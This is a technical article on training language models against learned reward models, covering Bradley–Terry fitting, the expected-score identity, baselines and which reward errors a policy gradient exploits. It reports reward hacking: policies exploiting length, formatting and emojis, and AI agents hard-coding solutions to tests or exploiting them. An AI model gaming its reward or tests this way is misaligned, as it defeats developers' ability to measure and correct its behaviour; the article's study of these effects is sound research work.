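# Score-function identities and the exploitability of learned reward models

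## Training a language model against a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers to the same question is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements by giving each answer a number. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model rates them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards the highly rated ones. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) now counts it as one part of post-training, the stage that turns a network good at continuing text into an assistant that answers questions.

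The reward model only approximates what people want, so its ratings contain errors, and training can push the language model towards outputs that receive high ratings for bad reasons. The training algorithm uses the score, which is the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the language model's parameters. Because the score averages to zero over the model's own samples, some reward errors have no average effect on training. The practical problems are to tell these harmless errors from the harmful ones and to find out whether they stay harmless when a training system takes shortcuts when drawing samples.

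### A language model as a distribution over outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it draws a token that ends the output. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

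Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the two-token output has probability 0.1. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and from here on "the policy" always means the language model being trained. The probabilities of all possible outputs to a prompt sum to one, so training cannot make one output more likely without making others less likely.

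Several settings change how a system draws outputs from this distribution. The system divides the model's raw token values by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so temperatures below 1 concentrate probability on likely tokens and temperatures above 1 spread it out. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Best-of-n draws $n$ complete outputs and keeps the one that the reward model rates highest.

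### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method's statistical aspects. In their example from a public dataset, one model named Jacob Zuma as the South African president, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Training a reward model turns many thousands of such labels into a function $r(x, y)$ that gives any output a number.

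The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. To fit the reward model, developers take $n$ recorded comparisons and look for the parameters $\varphi$ under which the recorded choices are most probable:

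$$\max_\varphi \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\varphi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\varphi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Developers often build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number.

Only differences appear in this formula, and that leaves something open. Take any reward function $r$ and add to it a quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the output. Then

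$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

and the new function fits every comparison exactly as well as the old one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the classical version of this result, in which a single constant shifts the values of all the items at once. With language models there is more freedom, because annotators normally compare two outputs to the same prompt and never an output to one prompt with an output to another. Each prompt can then have a constant of its own. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for RLHF: training determines rewards only up to a shift, and comparing them makes sense only where similar training comparisons connect the items.

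A real reward model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so the per-prompt constants cannot vary quite freely. The network will settle at some level for every prompt, but the comparisons did not determine that level, so a rating of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model of this kind. The team assembled 66,000 pairs of answers and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times, with the order of the two answers randomized to prevent position bias. They averaged the four judgements, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset. These steps all address errors that could affect the comparison between answers to the same prompt. None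 of them fixes the overall level of the ratings, because a model fitted to pairs does not need one. DeepSeek trained its separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers individually labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Labels on single answers do fix a level, so the free constant comes from using comparison data and is not a feature of all reward models.

### The objective and the training loop

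With a reward model in hand, developers look for a policy that earns high ratings without moving too far from where it started. Liu and colleagues write the standard objective, here with $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

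Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, typically the language model before reinforcement learning. The second term, the KL penalty, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The penalty is included because a policy that drifts far enough from the reference model can exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

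The free constant does not change which policy is best. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward changes the objective by the average of $c(x)$ over prompts, which is the same for every policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the corresponding observation about best-of-n. If a reward model's value equals the true reward plus a nonzero constant, it is wrong for every output but still ranks outputs correctly, so drawing more candidates cannot make the chosen output systematically worse.

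No one can compute the average over all possible outputs, so training estimates it from samples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the loop in plain words: the company presents the model with a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, spell out the same steps with more precision. At each training step the system takes a copy of the current policy and draws $K$ outputs from it for every prompt. The reward model gives each output $y_j$ a reward $r_j$. Then the system subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other outputs to the same prompt:

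$$\hat{A}_j = r_j - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq j} r_i$$

The number it subtracts is a baseline, and the difference $\hat{A}_j$ is the output's advantage. Rewards of 5, 3 and 1 give advantages of 3, 0 and −3. Rewards of 105, 103 and 101 give the same three advantages, so this baseline removes the prompt's free constant before the update. The update then raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of outputs with negative ones, subject to the KL penalty.

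The training loop never uses the true reward. The reward model's only contribution to the update is one score for each output sampled from the policy, and the update does not differentiate through the reward model. A large error on an output that is never sampled therefore has no effect on the update.

The model that writes the training outputs can differ from the model that the update changes. The sampler is the distribution the outputs come from, and the learner is the distribution whose log-probabilities the update differentiates. In DeepSeek's training, for example, the team generated 8,192 outputs at once for speed, split them randomly into 16 batches of 512, and updated the policy on one batch after another. By the sixteenth batch, the learner had changed fifteen times since the sampler generated the outputs. The training objective accounts for this by weighting each sample by an importance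 ratio, which is the learner's probability of the output divided by the sampler's.

Temperature can also create a mismatch between the sampler and the learner. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1 in its first stage of reinforcement learning but at 0.7 in its second, because higher values in that stage produced incoherent text. Changing the temperature changes the policy's distribution, so the sampler and the learner match only if the training code applies the same temperature when it computes the learner's log-probabilities.

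### Over-optimisation

The true reward is the quality that a reward model is meant to measure, and the reward error is the reward model's value minus the true reward for a given prompt and output. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's value keeps rising during training while the true reward stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar definition and attributes over-optimisation to excessive optimisation pressure, citing earlier experiments in which the gap between the two quantities grew predictably with the strength of optimisation. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the policy keeps changing after the reward model is fixed, and produces text less and less like the text in the limited set of comparisons the reward model learned from. They list response length, markdown formatting and emojis among the patterns that policies come to exploit.

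DeepSeek ran into the problem with its helpfulness reward model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, includes a supplementary plot of one training run of about 700 steps. The reward trended upwards throughout, while the share of programming-contest problems from Codeforces that the model solved at the first attempt fell. The team therefore used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

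The decline in contest programming may partly reflect a trade-off between two skills, not only errors in the ratings, because a helpfulness reward model is not meant to measure programming success. The run shows that reward can rise while the model gets worse. It does not measure the true reward, and few production runs could, because developers do not have access to it. Researchers who want the full curve usually simulate it, using a second, stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.

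Over-optimisation does not require gradient updates either, since selecting outputs by a flawed rating is enough to cause it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it also appears under best-of-n, where the policy's parameters do not change.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

Much recent reinforcement learning on language models uses verifiable rewards, which come from a rule or a test, instead of a reward model. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek required the final answer in a fixed format so that a rule could check it against the known solution. For programming problems, it used a compiler to run the model's code against prepared test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them succumb to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the rating, during large-scale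 training. Retraining the reward model would also have required a lot of computation. Tests also have flaws, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AI agents that hard-code solutions to the automated tests or exploit the tests themselves.

The distinction between verifiable and learned rewards affects how well evidence from one setting applies to the other. Most recent measurements of the effects of a mismatch between sampler and learner come from runs with verifiable rewards. The algebra of samples and gradients holds for any reward function, including a learned one, but the measured effect sizes may not carry over. A correctness check typically returns 0 or 1, so zero means a failed attempt and the average reward on a problem is the proportion of attempts that solve it. The average rating from a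 Bradley–Terry reward model contains the arbitrary constant $c(x)$, which can affect the update when sampler and learner differ unless a baseline removes it first. More fundamentally, a run whose checker makes almost no mistakes can provide good evidence about noisy or biased updates, but very little about how a policy exploits reward errors.

A reward error affects training only if it differs between outputs that the policy actually produces. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. Successive models had picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, so OpenAI compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, gave higher scores to the creature outputs in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI had never asked for goblins, but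 a modest, persistent difference in ratings among the policy's own samples was enough to spread them. OpenAI does not say whether a learned reward model produced the signal, and it gives no curve of true quality, so this is not a measured case of over-optimisation.

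## Why the expected score is zero, and what that leaves of the gradient

In symbols, the score of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$s_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The score of an output $y$ is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the policy, and a small step in its direction makes $y$ more likely. Policy-gradient training multiplies each sampled output's score by its reward and adds up the results. When the outputs are sampled from the policy itself, their expected score is zero, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient.

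### The identity in three lines

By the chain rule, the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$. To average the scores, multiply each one by the probability of its output, which cancels the denominator:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s_\theta(y \mid x)\big] &= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \\
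&= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the sum has no gradient.

The same three lines work for a single token. After a given prompt and prefix, the probabilities of all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary also sum to one, so

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = 0.$$

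*KL for a KL* (2026), a paper on training a language model to match a teacher model's token probabilities, calls this the score-function identity. A more descriptive name for both versions is the expected-score identity. The token version is stronger because it holds after every prefix separately. An output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the output's score is the sum of its token scores, and the identity for whole outputs follows from the token version.

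Token scores at different positions are also uncorrelated, because fixing the prefix fixes the scores of the earlier tokens, while the next token's score still averages to zero. The variance of the whole output's score is therefore the sum of the variances of its token scores, so the scores of long outputs tend to be larger in magnitude than those of short ones.

### Conditions

The outputs must come from the distribution whose log-probabilities the update differentiates. If they come from a different one, such as an older copy of the policy, the probability that weights each output does not cancel the score's denominator, and the average score is generally not zero.

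The sum must also cover every output that the distribution can produce, and this set (the distribution's support) must not change with the parameters. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of methods for estimating gradients from random samples, gives an example in which it does change. Suppose a number $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\theta$. Its density is $1/\theta$, so its score is $-1/\theta$ at every point, and the average score is therefore $-1/\theta$, not zero. The mean of $x$ is $\theta/2$, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $+1/2$, but calculating that derivative from the scores gives $-1/2$. Raising $\theta$ lowers the density at the existing points and adds new points at the upper end, and the scores account only for the lower density.

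A language model that samples from its full distribution avoids this problem because the softmax function, which turns raw token values into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability. Top-k and top-p sampling remove tokens, so they need separate treatment. The survey also lists smoothness conditions for exchanging the derivative and the integral, which matter for continuous distributions. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length, the sum over outputs is finite and can be differentiated term by term.

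### A policy with three outputs

A simple example is a policy that can give only three outputs, A, B and C, to one prompt. Its only parameters are three logits, one raw value for each output, which a softmax turns into probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An output's log-probability increases with its own logit at a rate of one minus its probability, and decreases with another output's logit at a rate equal to that other output's probability.

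| Output | Probability | True reward | Reward model | Score (logits of A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9) |

The reward model's output is correct for A and B but too high by 2 for C. For the logit of A, the average score is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.6 - 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0$, and the other two columns also average to zero.

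### From REINFORCE to a covariance

Training aims to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Changing the parameters changes how often each output appears, but not the reward that a fixed reward model gives it. The gradient therefore acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\, s_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

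The second step uses the chain rule again, in the form $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\, s_\theta$. A system estimates this average by drawing some outputs, multiplying each one's score by its reward, and taking the mean.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this method under the name REINFORCE. His rule changes each weight $w$ of a network by

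$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e, \qquad e = \frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial w},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate, $b$ is a baseline and $e$, which he called the characteristic eligibility, is the weight's entry in the score. The name is an acronym for the three factors: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". Williams proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward. If the rates differ but are all positive, the average update still points in a direction that increases the expected reward, unless the gradient is already zero. He also treated tasks in which a network acts for several steps and receives one reward at the end. There the rule adds up the eligibilities of all the steps, just as a language model's update adds up the token scores of an output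 that receives a single rating.

The expected-score identity allows another way of writing the gradient. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r, s_\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r\, s_\theta] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta]$$

Because $\mathbb{E}[s_\theta] = 0$, the last term vanishes, and

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \operatorname{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r(x,y),\, s_\theta(y \mid x)\big).$$

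*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) bases its analysis of training algorithms on this form. For a single parameter, the form means that training raises the parameter, on average, if the outputs that become more likely as it increases tend to earn higher rewards than the rest. The overall level of the rewards does not affect this average change.

In the three-output example, B earns nothing, so only A and C contribute:

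$$0.6 \times 1 \times (0.4, -0.3, -0.1) + 0.1 \times 2 \times (-0.6, -0.3, 0.9) = (0.12, -0.24, 0.12)$$

For logits, the gradient simplifies to each output's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward, which is 0.8 here. For B this gives $0.3 \times (0 - 0.8) = -0.24$. The logit of C rises as fast as that of A, even though the true reward of C is 0.

### Constants and baselines

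Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta] = 0$ to the gradient. Suppose the reward model returned 11, 10 and 12 in place of 1, 0 and 2. For the logit of A, the three outputs would then contribute

$$0.6 \times 11 \times 0.4 \;-\; 0.3 \times 10 \times 0.6 \;-\; 0.1 \times 12 \times 0.6 = 2.64 - 1.80 - 0.72 = 0.12,$$

the same as before. The entries for B and C also stay at −0.24 and 0.12. The individual contributions are much larger, but they cancel.

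A reward that is the same for every output therefore produces no update on average. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use this case to test a training system. If every output gets a reward of +1, the expected update should be zero after every prefix, so a nonzero expected update shows a mismatch between the model that generates the outputs and the model being trained.

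The free constant $c(x)$ of the Bradley–Terry model does not affect the expected gradient, for the same reason. The expected update for a prompt involves only outputs to that prompt, so the identity removes $c(x)$ for each prompt separately. A reward model whose ratings centre on 100 for one prompt and on −5 for another gives the same expected gradient as one whose ratings centre on zero for both, if the ratings differ by the same amounts within each prompt.

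Developers can also deliberately subtract a number from the reward, called the baseline $b$ in Williams's rule. This leaves the expected update unchanged if, given the prompt and the current parameters, $b$ is independent of the output whose reward it adjusts. The baseline can therefore be a fixed number, a running average of past rewards (one of Williams's own examples) or a second network's prediction of the reward for the prompt. Since the identity also holds after every prefix, the baseline for a token may depend on the text before it. In the training algorithm PPO, as Lambert describes it, a separate value network predicts the final reward at each token, and the prediction serves as that token's baseline.

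A baseline that depends on the output can change the expected gradient. In the extreme case, subtracting each output's own reward makes every advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing.

### Leave-one-out and the group mean

The baseline in the training loop above, the average reward of the other outputs in a prompt's group, is called the leave-one-out baseline. The policy draws the outputs independently, so given the prompt, this average is independent of the output whose reward it is subtracted from, and subtracting it does not change the expected gradient.

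Many systems subtract the mean of the whole group, which includes the output's own reward and so violates the independence condition. For a group of $G$ outputs with mean reward $\bar r$, where $b_j$ is the leave-one-out baseline of output $j$,

$$\bar r = \frac{r_j + (G-1)\,b_j}{G}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_j - \bar r = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big)(r_j - b_j).$$

Compared with the leave-one-out baseline, the group mean only shrinks every advantage by the same factor. The earlier rewards of 5, 3 and 1 now give advantages of 2, 0 and −2, which are two thirds as large as before. With 16 outputs, the factor is about 0.94. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for the shrinkage, provided that all prompts have groups of the same size. Han and Hu conclude that Dr. GRPO, an algorithm that uses the group mean, is practically equivalent to the leave-one-out method. The equivalence does not hold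 for algorithms that also divide by the group's standard deviation, because the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt.

With either baseline, a constant added to the reward cancels in every batch, not only on average. If all outputs to a prompt receive a reward of 10, every advantage is zero. With no baseline, or with one that does not shift with the constant, the constant cancels only on average, through the expected-score identity.

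### What happens in a single batch

The scores in a finite batch rarely average to exactly zero. Suppose A, B and C all earn a reward of 10, the system uses no baseline, and four draws produce A, A, A and B. For a softmax over logits, the average score of a batch is the observed share of each output minus its probability, which here is

$$(0.75 - 0.6,\; 0.25 - 0.3,\; 0 - 0.1) = (0.15, -0.05, -0.10).$$

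Multiplying by 10 gives an update of $(1.5, -0.5, -1.0)$ before the learning rate is applied. The policy moves towards A only because A came up more often than expected. Another batch might push it towards C. These movements average to zero over many batches drawn from the same policy, but training applies them one after another, and a constant reward does nothing to bring the policy back.

The size of this random movement depends on the variance of the score, known as the Fisher information:

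$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s_\theta(y \mid x)\, s_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

The formula does not need to subtract the mean score, because that mean is zero. With a constant reward $c$ and $n$ independent outputs, the update has mean zero and covariance matrix $c^2 F / n$. The noise is therefore largest in the directions where changing the parameters changes the policy's probabilities most. In the example, the score's variances for the three logits are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, which sum to 0.54. With a reward of 10 and four outputs, the total variance of the update is $100 \times 0.54 / 4 = 13.5$, so a typical update has length 3.7. The expected gradient under the original rewards of 1, 0 and 2 has length only 0.29.

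Rewards that do vary bring the same noise whenever the baseline leaves a constant behind. Han and Hu calculate how much. Let $m$ be the mean reward minus the baseline. Compared with subtracting the exact mean, the variance of the update grows by

$$\frac{m^2\, \mathbb{E}\|s_\theta\|^2 + 2m \operatorname{Cov}\big(r, \|s_\theta\|^2\big)}{n}.$$

When the leftover constant is large, the $m^2$ term dominates. The formulas give these total variances for the three-output policy with four draws. The expected direction is the same in all six cases.

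| Baseline | Rewards 1, 0, 2 | Rewards 11, 10, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 15.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Exact mean reward | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Without a baseline, adding 10 to the rewards multiplies the variance by about 109, so an equally precise gradient would require about 109 times as many outputs. The leave-one-out baseline completely removes the effect of the added constant. It is a little noisier than the exact mean because it estimates that mean from only three outputs.

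The exact mean is not quite the best baseline either. The variance is smallest when outputs with large scores count for more in the average:

$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s_\theta\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|s_\theta\|^2}$$

In the example, the best baseline is 0.756, against a mean of 0.8, and the gain is negligible. Han and Hu expect a larger gap in language models, because longer outputs have larger scores and often earn higher rewards, which would put the best baseline above the mean. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure the gap.

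A baseline changes more than variance. With the earlier rewards of 11, 10 and 12 and no baseline, any output the policy draws becomes more likely, and a single draw of B gives the update $(-6, 7, -1)$, a large step towards the lowest-rated output. With a baseline of 20, all advantages are negative, so any output drawn becomes less likely. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls the first pattern committal behaviour, because the policy tends to repeat whatever it has just done, and the second non-committal. The paper compared baselines with equal variance and found that they still led to different learning behaviour. It also proved that natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, can settle on an inferior policy with the minimum-variance baseline but is guaranteed to find the best one with some larger baselines.

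*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) makes the idea precise with a committal rate, which measures how quickly a policy commits to an action $a$ when every draw happens to be $a$. If $\pi_t(a)$ is the policy's probability of $a$ after $t$ updates, the committal rate is the largest power $\alpha$ for which $1 - \pi_t(a)$ shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-\alpha}$ (strictly, the supremum of such powers). When the rate is high, a run of chance draws can quickly leave the policy with almost no probability on other actions, so it rarely samples the alternatives that could correct it. The paper shows that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy if the baseline is the policy's expected reward. These proofs concern a small set of actions with known, fixed rewards, so they don't show how often chance commitment harms a language model trained on large batches.

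## Which reward-model errors a policy gradient can exploit

A reward model's rating of an output is the true reward plus a reward error. With $r^\star$ for the true reward and $\delta$ for the error,

$$r(x,y) = r^\star(x,y) + \delta(x,y).$$

The expected gradient is the covariance of the rating with the score. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \operatorname{Cov}(r^\star, s_\theta) + \operatorname{Cov}(\delta, s_\theta).$$

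Training on the true reward would follow the gradient $\nabla_\theta J^\star = \operatorname{Cov}(r^\star, s_\theta)$. The reward error $\delta$ adds only $\operatorname{Cov}(\delta, s_\theta)$ to this gradient, so rating every answer too high by 50 does not change it, while rating only long answers too high by 0.1 pushes the policy towards long answers.

In the three-output policy from the previous section, the reward model is right about A and B and overrates C by 2. The gradient splits as follows:

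$$\underbrace{(0.12, -0.24, 0.12)}_{\text{reward model}} = \underbrace{(0.24, -0.18, -0.06)}_{\text{true reward}} + \underbrace{(-0.12, -0.06, 0.18)}_{\text{reward error}}$$

The true reward alone would lower the logit of C, but the error raises it by three times that amount. The error also halves the increase in A's logit, even though A's rating is correct, because the outputs' probabilities must sum to 1.

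### Errors that leave the gradient exact

A reward can be wrong on every output and still give the exact gradient. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) and parallel work by Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) gave the classical result, called compatible function approximation. It is about approximating the value of each action (the total reward expected after it), but the same algebra applies to a reward for a whole output.

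Approximate the true reward by a weighted sum of the score's coordinates, $\hat r(y) = w^\top s_\theta(y)$, and choose the weights $w$ that minimise the mean squared error over the policy's own outputs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r^\star - w^\top s_\theta)\, s_\theta\big] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r\, s_\theta] = \mathbb{E}[r^\star s_\theta] = \nabla_\theta J^\star.$$

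The approximation's error is uncorrelated with the score, so it doesn't affect the gradient. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) states the two conditions for this separately. The approximation's derivative with respect to its weights must equal the score, and the least-squares fit must have converged. *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms* (2013) gives a geometric version of the argument. Each entry of the gradient is an inner product between the reward and one coordinate of the score, and projecting the reward onto a space that contains all those coordinates doesn't change the inner products.

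A policy with a single parameter shows how wrong such a reward can be. Suppose that raising $\theta$ by a small amount $h$ multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{h}$ and the odds of C against A by $e^{2h}$, and that the current probabilities are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The least-squares fit, with the mean true reward of 0.6 added as a constant, is then:

| Output | Probability | Score | True reward | Fitted reward |
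|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.40 |

B and C are equally bad. The fitted reward is much higher for B than for C, but both columns still give a gradient of −0.3. The original reward model (ratings of 1, 0 and 2) gives this policy a gradient of zero, because its error on C contributes +0.3. This policy therefore doesn't change at all, whereas the same error only slowed the three-logit policy.

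Developers instead fit reward models to comparisons, usually of outputs from models other than the policy, using a network whose features have no particular relation to the policy's score. Even a fit that met the conditions would meet them for only one policy, because updating the policy changes both its score and the distribution over which the errors must cancel.

### How little the identity rules out

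When every output has its own logit, the reward model's error adds $\pi_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)$ to the gradient for the logit of output $i$, where $\delta_i$ is the error on that output and $\bar\delta$ is the average error under the policy. These terms are all zero only if every output with positive probability has the same error. For a fully flexible softmax policy, then, only constant errors leave the gradient unchanged, so the expected-score identity alone gives little protection.

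A language model is less flexible than that. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different outputs of 20 tokens, and no model has nearly that many parameters. The space of errors on a single prompt that have zero covariance with the score is therefore enormous. An error pattern cancels if it varies from output to output without any relation to what the parameters control, roughly as noise does. But the parameters control length and formatting very well, and these are among the patterns that policies come to exploit.

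The cancellation also requires many samples. A training batch contains far fewer outputs than the model has parameters, so the scores of the sampled outputs are normally linearly independent. Any error that differs between outputs to the same prompt then moves the parameters in that batch, and noise-like errors cancel only over many batches.

### When the true reward rises

Whether training on the reward model improves the true reward depends on the angle between two gradients. If the policy takes small steps along $\nabla_\theta J$, and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps, the chain rule gives

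$$\frac{dJ^\star}{dt} = \nabla_\theta J^\star \cdot \nabla_\theta J = \|\nabla_\theta J^\star\|^2 + \nabla_\theta J^\star \cdot \operatorname{Cov}(\delta, s_\theta).$$

A small, plain gradient step on the learned reward raises the true reward if the gradients of the two rewards have a positive inner product. This inner product is the squared length of the true gradient plus the error's contribution. It is always positive when the error's gradient is shorter than the true gradient, and it can be positive when the error's gradient is longer. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's step separately, which changes the weights in the inner product and can change its sign.

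For the three-logit policy, the squared length is 0.0936 and the error contributes −0.0288, so the true reward initially rises at a rate of 0.0648, about 31% below the squared length. Two thirds of this increase comes from lowering the logit of B, which scores below average under both the reward model and the true reward.

That source of improvement runs out. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the current probabilities of A, B and C, the inner product simplifies to

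$$\frac{dJ^\star}{dt} = 2a\,(b - c)\,(ab + ac + bc),$$

which is positive only while B is more likely than C. Following the exact gradient in small steps from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true reward climbs to about 0.70 at $t \approx 3.4$, when B and C both have a probability of about 0.15. After that it falls. Once B has practically vanished, the rate is $-2a^2c^2$, and every further step takes probability from A and gives it to C. In the end the policy produces only C, with an average rating of 2 and a true reward of 0.

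This is a small example of over-optimisation with a fixed reward model. The error on C stayed at 2, but the error's covariance with the score depends on the policy's current probabilities. The angle between the gradients at the start of training therefore does not show where training will end.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) follows this process over whole training runs and classifies errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward. Its theory assumes one prompt, a finite set of outputs, exact gradients, infinitesimally small steps and no KL penalty. Each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the parameters.

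| Reward error | Effect on training | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets a higher rating than the best output | The policy can settle on the bad output | Harmful |
| A bad output gets a middling rating and starts out more likely than the best one | The policy can stall at the bad output | Harmful |
| A wrong rating lies below the policy's initial average rating | The output generally attracts no probability | Benign, unless it is the best output |
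| Outputs with very low initial probability get wrong ratings | Little effect for a limited time | Benign |
| A mediocre output gets a low rating and starts out more likely than the best one | The policy can move to the best output sooner | Beneficial |

A benign error can still change the gradient. If the reward model rated C at −1 instead of 2 in the three-logit example, the true reward would rise at 0.108, faster than the 0.0936 from training on the true reward. C is rated below average either way, so the error only makes its probability fall faster. Since training with exact gradients never lowers the average rating, an output that starts below the average stays below it. Its probability can still rise if it shares features with highly rated outputs, because raising their probability can raise its own.

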